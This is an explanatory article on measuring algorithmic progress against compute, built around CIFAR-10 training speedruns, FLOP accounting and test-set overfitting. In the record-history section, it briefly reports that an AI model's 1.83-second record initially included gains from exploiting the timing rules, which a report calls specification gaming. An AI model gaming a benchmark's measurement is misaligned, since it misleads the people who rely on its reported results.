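# Separating algorithmic progress from compute scaling with fixed-dataset training speedruns

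## How a gain in accuracy is divided between algorithms and compute

Algorithmic progress in machine learning reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Benchmark scores also rise because of more computing power and better data. A laboratory that releases a better model has usually changed its methods, used more chips and gathered more text or images, so the new score alone does not show how much each contributed. One way to measure algorithmic progress separately is to keep the data and target score fixed and count the operations, or the seconds, that successive generations of methods take to reach that score. Public speedruns use this approach, with entrants competing to train a model to a fixed score on a fixed dataset in the least time or the fewest steps, on stated hardware.

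### Training a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "ship" for a photograph. The classifiers here are neural networks, which are long formulas with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training starts with mostly random weights. The training program runs a batch of labelled examples through the network (the forward pass), compares the outputs with the correct labels, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error (the backward pass), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. The training recipe is everything that defines a run apart from its data and size: the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for shifting the weights), the schedule of step sizes, the initial weights,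 and augmentation (random alterations of the examples, such as mirroring an image).

Accuracy is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly. It changes in jumps, one example at a time, so training reduces a smoother quantity, the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over examples. A probability of 0.5 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, though both count as correct. Language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), are commonly scored by the loss itself, and lower is better.

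A network with enough weights can memorize its training examples, so researchers measure performance on a test set not used in training. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) held back 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens of web text for testing.

Several of the cases below use CIFAR-10, a dataset assembled by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Krizhevsky's page, it has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. No image belongs to two classes. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 test images. Random guessing scores 10%. The network receives each image as 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel.

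### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPs is a count of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Nearly all the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying a weight by an input and adding the product to a running total. Each multiply-add is two FLOPs.

A small convolutional layer in the middle of an image network might have an input of 32 × 32 positions with 16 numbers at each. The layer has 16 filters, each a block of 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 weights, which slide across the input and produce one number at every position. Each output number takes 144 multiply-adds, and there are 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 output numbers, so one image takes 2,359,296 multiply-adds, or about 4.7 million FLOPs. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, which is twice the product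 of output channels, output height, output width, input channels and the squared filter width. It also includes a bias and an activation function for each output, but here those add less than one per cent if the activation is simple.

Training costs about three times the forward pass. The backward pass has to compute, for each layer, how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's input, and according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, each of these takes roughly as much work as the forward pass did. (The first layer is cheaper, because nothing lies before it to receive an error signal.) Hence

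training FLOPs ≈ 3 × forward FLOPs per image × images × epochs.

For the layer above, this comes to 14.2 million FLOPs per image, 7.1 × 10¹¹ for one epoch of CIFAR-10 and 7.1 × 10¹² for ten. A network's total is the sum over its layers. The network in Jordan (2024), *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, took 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to train for 9.9 epochs, about fifty times as much as this single layer takes for ten. *BARTER* (2026), a paper on training sparse networks, gives the same rule as six times the forward multiply-adds. Some software counts a multiply-add as one FLOP instead of two, so a comparison that mixes the two conventions is off by a factor of two.

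Language models allow a shortcut. In the convolutional layer each of the 2,304 weights does its work 1,024 times per image, once at every position. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each weight does its work once per token, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOPs per weight and training about 6. With N parameters and D training tokens the training compute is

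C = 6ND.

Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens thus takes 6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Kaplan and colleagues, who derived the rule, dropped an attention term that grows with context length because it is small when the model is wide relative to that length. Their parameter count, N, also excludes the table that turns tokens into vectors. Later work on the "Chinchilla" scaling law included it, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, so two papers can give different compute figures for the same small model.

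If a model's architecture is secret or badly documented, a cruder way to estimate its training compute is to multiply the chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by its utilization, the share of that peak which the program achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of the group's model database, applies this method to ImageGPT, a 2020 image model. About 2,500 days on a V100 chip at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, with an assumed utilization of 0.3, gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the utilization is usually a guess.

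### Three comparisons

Suppose researchers train an older and a newer recipe on the same dataset with three budgets. The numbers are invented.

| Training compute | Older recipe | Newer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOPs | 74% | 80% |
| 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 80% | 88% |
| 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 84% | 91% |

If an older training recipe reaches 80% accuracy with 10¹⁵ FLOPs and a newer one reaches it with 10¹⁴, the compute-equivalent gain is 10, the factor by which the older method's training compute would have to grow to match the newer one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, argued for this measure because accuracy points are so hard to add up. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder than going from 89% to 94%, whereas a tenfold saving in compute is the same size at any accuracy. The factor of 10 applies only to the 80% target, however. Dehghani, Arnab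 and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, warn that a method which reaches some quality twice as fast as its rival may reach a slightly higher quality later, or never. Part of the factor may also come from tuning. If the designers of the older recipe cared about final accuracy and not about compute, an afternoon of retuning it for speed might shrink the factor considerably.

At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the newer recipe scores 88% and the older one 80%. Both use the same data and compute, so the entire eight-point gain comes from the recipe. Expressing that gain as a multiple of compute requires the older recipe's results at larger budgets, and in the table the older recipe reaches only 84% even at 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

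When a newer recipe reaches higher accuracy with less compute, growth in compute explains none of the gain. In this example, the newer recipe at 10¹⁵ FLOPs beats the older one at 10¹⁶ by four points. Dehghani and colleagues consider this the only meaningful kind of claim about total training compute. They reject the weaker claim that a method is almost as good with much less compute, since the method that used more might do just as well on a small budget if someone tuned it for one. The comparison shows that the newer recipe is more efficient and gives a lower bound on the efficiency gain (at least a factor of 10 at 84% accuracy here), but not its exact size. Jordan's comparison of CIFAR-10 results from 2011 and 2024 is of this kind, with the later result using 26 times fewer operations.

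A new model usually has both a better recipe and a bigger budget. For example, an older recipe might reach 80% accuracy at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and a newer one 91% at 10¹⁶. Changing the recipe first might attribute eight of the eleven points to the recipe and three to compute, while changing the budget first would attribute seven to the recipe and four to compute. Neither order is the right one, so the division of accuracy points depends on a choice that can't be settled from the data.

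Compute-equivalent gains avoid the problem by measuring both causes in the same unit. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen older method. With a gain of 10, a run of 10¹⁶ FLOPs has an effective compute of 10¹⁷, a hundred times the original budget, with a factor of ten from each cause. This split is unambiguous only if the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because it may vary. The newer method with compute C/f(C) matches the older one with compute C. The gain also varies in the table. By interpolation, the newer recipe would reach 84% at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, a gain of roughly 30 rather than 10.

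*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names what the first two comparisons measure when cost is in dollars. The access effect is the fall in the cost of a given performance, and the performance effect is the gain in performance at a given budget. Both are hard to measure outside controlled experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) searched existing language models for ones that matched earlier capabilities with less compute, and found reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because so few models qualify.

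### Operations, seconds and dollars

Laboratories ultimately care about dollar cost, but changes in it have several causes. Pilz and colleagues separate two of them. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine the performance those operations achieve. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOPs needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 image network, had fallen 10-fold in four years, while entrants in a public contest had cut the dollar cost of the same target 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The drop in dollar cost also reflects newer chips, cheaper cloud rental and better use of the hardware.

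Measuring training in seconds has a similar defect, because the time can fall without any change in the learning. Jordan timed a training run of 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs at 3.83 seconds, and at 3.29 seconds after a compiler rearranged the code to suit the chip. The learning was the same, but utilization rose from about 0.94 to 1.09 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Researchers who want to isolate the training recipe therefore count operations, since the count is the same on a 2012 chip as on a 2026 chip. A speedrun record in seconds on fixed hardware excludes the effects of chip prices and chip generations, but it still combines gains from better recipes with gains from better programming.

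The FLOP count also leaves out things that affect training time, and memory traffic is probably the most important of them. A chip must fetch numbers before it can multiply them. *MLSYSIM*, a 2026 paper on modelling computing systems, gives Nvidia's H100 a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so any task with fewer than about 295 FLOPs per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. The convolutional layer above reads and writes some 33,000 numbers per image in its forward pass. At two bytes each, and if every one travels to or from main memory, that is about 72 FLOPs per byte, which would limit an H100 to about a quarter of its peak. Two recipes with equal FLOPs can therefore differ severalfold in time. For large distributed training runs, Epoch AI gives a typical utilization of 30–50%.

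The operation count also leaves out numerical precision. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024) note in *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture* that multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes less energy and moves less data than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, but both count the same. The formula can also miss operations that the chip performs. Prashanthi and colleagues checked their formulas against hardware counters and came within 15% for four of five networks. For the fifth, MobileNet, the formula gave 29.3 billion operations but the chip executed 46.4 billion, because the chip processes numbers in blocks of fixed size and the network's small layers left much of each block empty. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark that has AI systems improve language-model training, excludes optimizer updates from its count, so the extra operations of an elaborate optimizer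 are not counted.

Much of this cancels in a ratio between two similar networks at the same precision, but not when the newer method replaces operations that chips run efficiently with ones they run inefficiently. Dehghani and colleagues give the standard example of sparse networks, whose theoretical FLOPs can fall by orders of magnitude without a matching speed-up.

The FLOPs, seconds and dollars that speedruns report cover only the final training run. They exclude search compute, which is the FLOPs used in the experiments that led to the recipe.

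### What a fixed dataset takes out of view

If both recipes train on the same 50,000 images, better data cannot explain the difference between them. The design is meant to rule out that explanation, but it also excludes one of the ways in which AI improves. Mirroring an image counts as part of the recipe, but the rules forbid collecting new images, filtering out bad ones or having a stronger model write training text. The excluded gains may be large. In a 2026 newsletter essay, Epoch AI argued that much of what researchers have labelled algorithmic progress in language models may really be progress in data. It cited DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute.

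A fixed dataset can also make the older method look worse than it would in practice. When Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute, they imagined scaling up the old models with more parameters and the additional data needed to avoid overfitting. CIFAR-10 has no additional data, so extra compute can only go into a larger network or more passes over the same images. Kaplan and colleagues found for language models that returns diminish when model size grows but the dataset doesn't. An older method may therefore never reach the target accuracy, whatever its compute budget, in which case no finite compute-equivalent gain exists.

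### Why forecasters want the split

Forecasters can project training compute from chip production, chip prices, electricity and announced spending. Epoch AI tracks these inputs in its *AI scaling* research to judge whether growth can last to the end of the decade. Algorithmic progress has no comparable inputs, so the only guide to its future rate is its past rate, which can be measured only after separating out the contribution of compute. For this reason, Epoch AI asks researchers in *Please Report Your Compute* to publish the compute behind each result.

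The division between algorithms and compute matters because the two factors multiply. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, for a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called the product speculative because the 25-fold figure came from image classifiers and the 300,000-fold figure mostly from other systems. Uncertainty about the algorithmic factor also compounds over time. Epoch AI's essay estimated current software progress, including better data, at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over three years, those bounds compound to 8-fold and 125,000-fold.

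## CIFAR-10 in 2011 and 2024: higher accuracy with 26 times fewer operations

*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best published result at the start of 2011, using a convolutional network trained on graphics cards. In 2024 Jordan's program airbench94 reached 94%. Jordan noted that the 2011 method used 26 times more FLOPs, and concluded that the improvement "can be attributed entirely to algorithmic progress rather than compute scaling". Both programs train on the same 50,000 images, so better data played no part.

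### Reconstructing the factor of 26

Jordan states the factor without showing the calculation. The reconstruction below uses the architecture and training schedule in the 2011 paper, with one assumption about the number of epochs and another about the connections between layers.

The best network of Cireşan and colleagues has 300 maps in each convolutional layer. A map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces. The filters stay inside the image, so a 3 × 3 filter turns a 32 × 32 input into a 30 × 30 map. After each convolution, a max-pooling layer shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest number in each small square, which takes almost no computation.

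| Layer | Output size | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 colour channels to 300 maps | 30 × 30 | 7.29 million |
| Convolution, 300 maps to 300 maps | 8 × 8 | 51.84 million |
| Convolution, 300 maps to 300 maps | 2 × 2 | 3.24 million |
| Three fully connected layers | 300, 100 and 10 | 0.12 million |
| Total | | 62.5 million |

That is 125 million FLOPs for the forward pass, 375 million with the backward pass, and 1.9 × 10¹³ for one epoch of 50,000 images. (Allowing for the first layer's cheaper backward pass would lower the training totals by 4%.)

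The paper gives no epoch count for CIFAR-10, but it gives the step size, which started at 0.001 and was multiplied by 0.993 after every epoch. The runs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, used the same schedule and ended at a step size of 0.00003 after 500 epochs, which matches 0.001 × 0.993⁵⁰⁰. If the CIFAR-10 runs also lasted 500 epochs, each took 9.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. That is 26.0 times airbench94's 3.6 × 10¹⁴, so Jordan very probably made the same assumptions.

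The two totals also seem to follow the same counting convention, because applying the same rules to airbench94's architecture gives 118 million multiply-adds per image and 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for its 9.9 epochs, within 3% of Jordan's figure. The 2024 network therefore uses almost twice as many operations per image as the 2011 one. The whole saving comes from shorter training, with about ten passes through the images instead of 500.

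The epoch count is the less secure of the two assumptions. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) used the same 0.993 decay but trained for around 800 epochs on MNIST, with little improvement after 500. At 800 epochs the factor would be 42 instead of 26. It could also be much lower, because training in the 2012 paper stopped when the step size reached its minimum or the error on the undistorted training images fell to zero. If the 2011 program followed the same rule, and a network with 300 maps memorized its training images early, a run might have ended after 100 epochs, which would make the factor about 5. The two budgets would be equal at 19 epochs, but that would have taken less than three hours on the 2011 hardware. The 2011 paper describes training large networks "within days", and 500 epochs would have taken three days.

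The other assumption is that every map in one layer feeds every map in the next. For MNIST, Cireşan and colleagues removed connections at random to save time, and they do not say whether they did the same for CIFAR-10. With half of the connections between maps removed, the factor would fall from 26 to about 15, and with nine-tenths removed, to about 5. It could not fall much further, because the first layer has only three input channels and over 500 epochs it alone uses two to three times as many operations as all of airbench94's training. In the paper's timings, an epoch took 2.1 times as long with 300 maps as with 200, which is the ratio expected if the maps were fully connected. With a fixed number of connections per map, the ratio would be 1.5. Removing a constant fraction of the connections would also fit the timings, so they don't rule out every kind of sparse connection.

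The true factor may therefore be anywhere from about 5 to about 40, or below 5 if training was both short and sparse. But it is hard to get an estimate below one, and Jordan's argument requires only that the factor be at least one.

### From 74 hours to three seconds

Training time fell by far more than the number of operations. At 532 seconds per epoch, the 300-map network took 74 hours to train for 500 epochs. The compiled version of airbench94 trains in 3.29 seconds, 81,000 times faster. Fewer operations account for a factor of 26, and faster execution of each operation accounts for the remaining factor of 3,100.

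Better chips explain only part of the factor of 3,100. Cireşan and colleagues had two GTX 480 and two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia rated at about 1.35 and 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s per card in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates Jordan's A100 at 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which airbench94 uses. The A100's peak speed is 200 to 230 times that of each older card. A factor of about 16 comes from the A100's special units for low-precision arithmetic, since its ordinary 32-bit peak is 19.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

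Higher utilization accounts for the rest, a factor of 13 to 16. The 2011 program performed about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ training FLOPs per second, between 2% and 3% of its card's peak, while airbench94 reaches 35% of its own card's peak. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older program, because its 532 seconds also included a check on all the training images and a run through the test set. Counting those forward passes adds about 40% to the operations and raises the older program's utilization to between 3% and 4%.

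One reason for the low figure is that the 2011 program updated the weights after every image, which gives a graphics card little to do in parallel. Jordan updates them once per 1,024 images. Batch size is part of the training recipe, so some of the 3,100 comes from a recipe improvement that the FLOP count doesn't measure. A comparison in seconds would include that improvement, but it would also wrongly attribute the roughly 200-fold rise in peak chip speed to the recipe.

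Comparing results from the same generation of graphics cards removes the effect of better hardware. Alex Krizhevsky began his code library *cuda-convnet* in 2011, and it required a GTX 400 or 500 series card. Its documentation lists 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 25 minutes of training and 89% after 75 minutes. Even at its full rated speed, a GTX 580 performs only 7.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs in 75 minutes. If the 2011 run lasted 500 epochs, Krizhevsky exceeded its accuracy by more than eight points with less compute and no better hardware.

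### What more compute bought in 2011

Jordan's comparison shows that the gain did not require more compute. The opposite test is to keep the 2011 recipe and increase the compute. Cireşan and colleagues ran a small version of this test by widening their network. The operation counts below assume full connection.

| Maps per layer | Multiply-adds per image | Test error | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
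| 100 | 8.6 million | 20.26% | 111 |
| 200 | 29.4 million | 19.90% | 248 |
| 300 | 62.5 million | 19.51% | 532 |
| 400 | 107.8 million | 19.54% | 875 |

Going from 100 to 300 maps multiplied the compute by about seven and lowered the error by 0.75 points. Going to 400 maps brought no further improvement. Randomly shifting the training images by up to 5% cut the error of the 100-map network from 28.87% to 20.26%, with no more operations per image in the network itself. If the gain between 100 and 300 maps had continued as a power law, reaching 6% error by widening the network alone would have required about 10²⁷ times more compute.

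Widening the network was a poor use of the extra compute, and the same group, Cireşan and colleagues, found a better one in their 2012 paper. They added a convolutional layer and distorted the training images more strongly. Single networks averaged 15.91% error on unprocessed images, with roughly one and a half times the operations per image. Averaging the predictions of eight networks, some of them trained on images with altered contrast, gave an error of 11.21%, compared with a mean of 17.42% for the eight separately. At 500 epochs each, the eight networks would have taken about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, twelve times the 2011 budget and 300 times that of airbench94. The extra compute improved accuracy, but only to 88.79%, about five points short of 94%.

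The share of progress credited to algorithms in such a test depends heavily on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that algorithms look less important when the target is easy, because early models soon reach it with more compute, and seem to account for almost all of the gain when it is hard. The choice of target can change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold. On CIFAR-10, 82% accuracy would have been an easy target for 2011 methods, while 94% was probably out of reach however much compute they used. Jordan's claim avoids this problem because accuracy rose while compute fell, but for the same reason it gives only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain.

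Jordan also published programs for higher targets, which reach 95% with 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 96% with 7.2 × 10¹⁵. The reconstructed 2011 budget is almost 7 times the first figure but only 1.3 times the second. If the 2011 run lasted fewer than 384 epochs, it used less compute than the 96% program. *CIFAR-10 Airbench*, the documentation of Jordan's code, lists a later program that reaches 96% with 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about a third of the reconstructed 2011 budget.

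Extra compute also reduces error more under the newer recipe. The 96% program uses 20 times as much compute as the 94% program and makes a third fewer errors. In 2011, a sevenfold increase in compute reduced the error by less than 4% in relative terms. The comparison is rough because Jordan also adjusted the architecture and the data augmentation for the 96% target.

### Whether the 94% is genuine

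airbench94 uses test-time augmentation, meaning that it averages its predictions over six shifted and mirrored copies of each test image. Without it the accuracy is 93.2%. The 2011 paper mentions no such averaging, so the fairer comparison is a rise of 12.7 points instead of 13.5. The six copies cost about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs over the whole test set, or 4% of the training budget. Anyone who insists on 94% without averaging can take Jordan's 95% program, which scores 94.4% that way and still uses far less compute than the 2011 network.

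A more serious worry is that researchers have tuned their methods to the same 10,000 test images for more than a decade, and speedruns explicitly target accuracy on those images. Some of the improvement might therefore come from choices that happen to suit these images and would not help on others.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested this by building a new test set of about 2,000 images. They drew on the same image collection as the original dataset, matched its mix of subjects, and followed its labelling instructions. All 30 models they tried did worse on the new images. An early network of Krizhevsky's fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, a 110-layer ResNet from 93.5% to 85.2%, and the best model from 97.1% to 93.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

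new accuracy ≈ 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.5.

Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test images than older ones did, whereas they should have lost more if years of tuning had only fitted the old images. Each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.6 points on the new one. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), put the gain at 1.7 points. The 2018 formula converts 80.5% on the old test set to about 65% on the new one, and 94% to about 87%, so the gap between 2011 and 2024 would widen from 13.5 points to about 22. This is an extrapolation, since the 30 models did not include airbench94 or the 2011 network.

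Recht and colleagues attributed the general drop to a slight difference between the two sets of images. They also found that about 800 of the original test images were near-duplicates of others in the dataset, and that most models classified 99% to 100% of these correctly. The near-duplicates could explain at most one percentage point of the drop.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this more directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. For each of eight CIFAR-10 architectures, they made 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 random configurations on each split. They then compared the configuration that did best on the test images with the one that did best on separate validation images. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The increase was 0.11 points for ResNet-9, a network from an earlier speedrun.

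Speedrun entrants search more persistently than this, tuning by hand and starting from one another's results. Fregonara and colleagues drew each configuration independently, and they warn that iterative tuning could produce larger gaps. Still, the inflation would have to be about a hundred times larger to explain the rise in accuracy since 2011. It matters more for the small steps between successive records. One of Jordan's additions, a new schedule for mirroring images, raised mean accuracy from 93.92% to 94.01%. That gain is no larger than the inflation for ResNet-9, but Jordan also found gains from the schedule on other configurations and on ImageNet.

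Jordan also checked for overfitting by running the 96% program on three other datasets, without retuning it except to switch off mirroring for the house-number dataset. Jordan compared the results with the best published ones for ResNet-18, a standard network that scores about the same on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Jordan's 96% program |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 77.54% | 79.27% |
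| CINIC-10 (the CIFAR-10 classes, with more images) | 87.58% | 87.78% |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 97.35% | 97.38% |

None of these results used Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a square of each training image. A recipe that worked only on CIFAR-10 should have fallen behind ResNet-18 on at least one dataset, and Jordan's did not. But Jordan's program used test-time augmentation and ResNet-18 did not, and Jordan thinks ResNet-18 would likely win if it used it too. On CIFAR-10, test-time augmentation adds almost half a point at this level of accuracy, more than the program's whole lead on CINIC-10 or SVHN. The test also covers only the 96% program, while the factor of 26 comes from airbench94. All three datasets consist of small images much like those of CIFAR-10.

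### Sufficient compute and historical cause

Researchers in 2011 had enough compute to train a network to about 94% accuracy, but they didn't know how. At the speed Cireşan and colleagues achieved, one of their cards could have run the operations in Jordan's recipe, airbench94, in just under three hours.

Growing compute may still have helped produce that knowledge. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that computing speed still limited the design of convolutional networks, because researchers set so many of the parts by trial and error. Their CIFAR-10 table alone reports 61 training runs. At 500 epochs each, these would have taken 77 days on one graphics card. The group's CPU code was 10 to 60 times slower, so the same runs would have taken two to thirteen years on a single CPU.

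Small improvements need even more runs to confirm, because accuracy varies by chance from one run to the next. Jordan calculates that confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs on average. Those runs take 7.3 minutes with airbench94 on an A100. At the 2011 speed they would have taken 16 days, so a researcher could have tested perhaps two dozen such ideas in a year.

Progress toward high accuracy also involved training runs that used more compute. *CIFAR-10 Airbench* reports that standard ResNet-18 training to 96% accuracy takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, more than three times the reconstructed 2011 figure and ten times what the later speedrun program needs. Some of the speedrun techniques also came from larger projects. For example, airbench94 relies on batch normalization, a method of rescaling the numbers inside a network. Researchers might have found it with small experiments, but Sergey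 Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, tested it on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

People disagree about how far such discoveries depend on large experiments. In an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant thought that large experiments probably play some part. Another replied that people looking for more efficient methods mostly run small experiments and extrapolate from them. CIFAR-10 offers some support for both views. A single run is tiny by the standards of 2024, but Jordan trained 10,000 networks for each of several settings to measure how much the results vary, and 10,000 runs of airbench94 take almost 400 times as much compute as the 2011 network.

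## CIFAR-10 speedrun records from 2017 to 2026, and what made them faster

Jordan's airbench94 is one of a series of programs written since 2017 to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. The series began with DAWNBench, a Stanford University contest to train the fastest or cheapest classifier that reached that target (Howard, 2018, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*). The contest ended in 2020, but later competitors kept its target, which is also the accuracy that Andrej Karpathy reported for a human in 2011.

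### The records

| Program | Year | Seconds to 94% | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Johnson's DAWNBench entry | 2018 | 341 | one GPU |
| David Page, first version | 2018 | about 76 | one V100 |
| David Page, final version | 2019 | 26 | one V100 |
| Last DAWNBench winner | 2019 | 10 | eight V100s |
| hlb-CIFAR10 | 2023 | 6.3 | one A100 |
| airbench94, compiled | 2024 | 3.29 | one A100 |
| airbench94 with Muon | 2024 | 2.59 | one A100 |
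| Hiverge | by 2026 | 1.98 | one A100 |
| Fulcrum | 2026 | 1.83 | one A100 |

Howard's group, fast.ai, won both CIFAR-10 training categories of a contest in April 2018. Ben Johnson, a fast.ai student working independently, had the fastest entry on a single GPU (graphics chip). According to Cambridge Network's *sets new deep learning standard* (2018), Johnson used a smaller network, larger steps and lower-precision arithmetic. David Page of Myrtle.AI then trained 4.5 times faster than Johnson, which works out to about 76 seconds, and beat the contest's overall winner with one-eighth as many GPUs.

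Page's final version took 26 seconds. Lambda's *ResNet9* quotes an earlier estimate by Page that training would take 40 seconds on a V100 running at full efficiency. Using the chip more efficiently therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, and Page must also have reduced the number of operations.

The developer tysam-code rewrote Page's program as *hlb-cifar10* and tuned it on the newer A100. According to tysam-code, the first version took about 18.1 seconds and the last just under 6.3. The project's stated goal was to get below two seconds in under two years. Jordan started from the *hlb-cifar10* code and reached 3.29 seconds in April 2024, then 2.59 seconds with a new optimizer called Muon.

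Hiverge, a company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, produced the first program to get below two seconds. Its product, the Hive, uses AI to write and test algorithms. In *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*, a talk published by Mindstone, a co-founder explains that the user supplies existing code, a description of the problem, data and an evaluation file that defines what to optimize. A language model proposes changes to the code, and the system develops the solution over many rounds. The approach grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind project in which a language model wrote many candidate programs, most of them wrong, and the search built on the correct ones.

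The talk illustrates the method with loading Airbus cargo planes, where the Hive turned a planner that did nothing into a 1,600-line program. It doesn't cover CIFAR-10. Kahn (2025), in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, reports that the Hive made an already optimized training algorithm three times faster, but doesn't name the algorithm. Hiverge's CIFAR-10 program is only 1.3 times faster than Jordan's Muon version. It keeps a whitened first layer and a Muon-style optimizer from earlier records, both described below.

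*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (Fulcrum, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude Fable 5 reached the 1.83-second time by improving Hiverge's program, mainly by making it train on shrunken images first. The exact time is 1.828 seconds, after Fulcrum removed the gains from exploiting the timing.

### What the clock includes

DAWNBench let entrants choose their hardware, so they could win the speed category by using more of it. Its last winner finished in 10 seconds on eight V100s with a modified version of Page's program. That is 80 GPU-seconds, three times as many as Page needed on one chip. Lambda got no speed-up from a second GPU, because the chips spent so long exchanging updates. Jordan's rule of a single A100 prevents entrants from adding GPUs, so they have to improve either the training recipe or the way the program uses the chip.

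Jordan starts timing when the program first gets access to the training data and stops when it has produced predictions for the test images. A program can therefore do any work that doesn't depend on the data before timing starts, such as warming up the GPU on dummy data or compiling its code, which may take several minutes. Compilation saves airbench94 0.54 seconds per run, so a three-minute compilation saves time overall only after about 330 runs. Someone training a single network would finish sooner with the uncompiled version.

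Entrants also have a reason to move work before the start of the clock. In *CIFAR-10 Airbench*, the Muon script loads the images into the GPU's memory before starting the clock, but calculates the first layer's filters from 5,000 training images after starting it. Fulcrum found that preparing all the altered training images before timing began would have cut its record from 1.828 to 1.766 seconds, a reduction nearly half as large as its genuine improvement over Hiverge.

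Time spent on predictions counts towards the total, but the rules allow any amount of test-time augmentation. Entrants can therefore shorten the training run by doing a little extra work at the end. Jordan stops at six copies of each image because further copies take more time than they save.

A program qualifies if its mean accuracy over many runs is at least 94%, so one lucky run is not enough. The accuracy of single airbench94 runs has a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points. If the rules accepted the best of 200 runs, an entrant could aim about 0.35 points lower and drop two or three of the ten epochs. Entrants also have no reason to exceed the target, because higher accuracy takes more training time. airbench94 averages 94.01%, so nearly half of its runs end below 94%. In *Recent Releases of hlb-cifar10*, tysam-code describes a version that instead trained slightly longer so that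 a newcomer's first run would usually reach 94%.

The mean accuracy has some sampling error. Jordan averaged 1,000 runs of airbench94 but only 200 of the Muon version, and both scored 94.01%. If the Muon version's runs vary as much as airbench94's, the standard error of its mean is 0.009 points, almost as large as its margin over the target. This error matters little, because gaining 0.01 points of accuracy takes about a tenth of an epoch, or 1% of the training time.

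### How airbench94 saves epochs

Jordan started from a network with seven convolutional layers and 1.97 million weights, tuned its step size and other settings, and then added one technique at a time.

| Technique added | Epochs to 94% | A100-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 18.3 |
| Patch whitening | 21 | 8.0 |
| Identity initialization | 18 | 6.8 |
| Faster bias learning | 13.5 | 5.1 |
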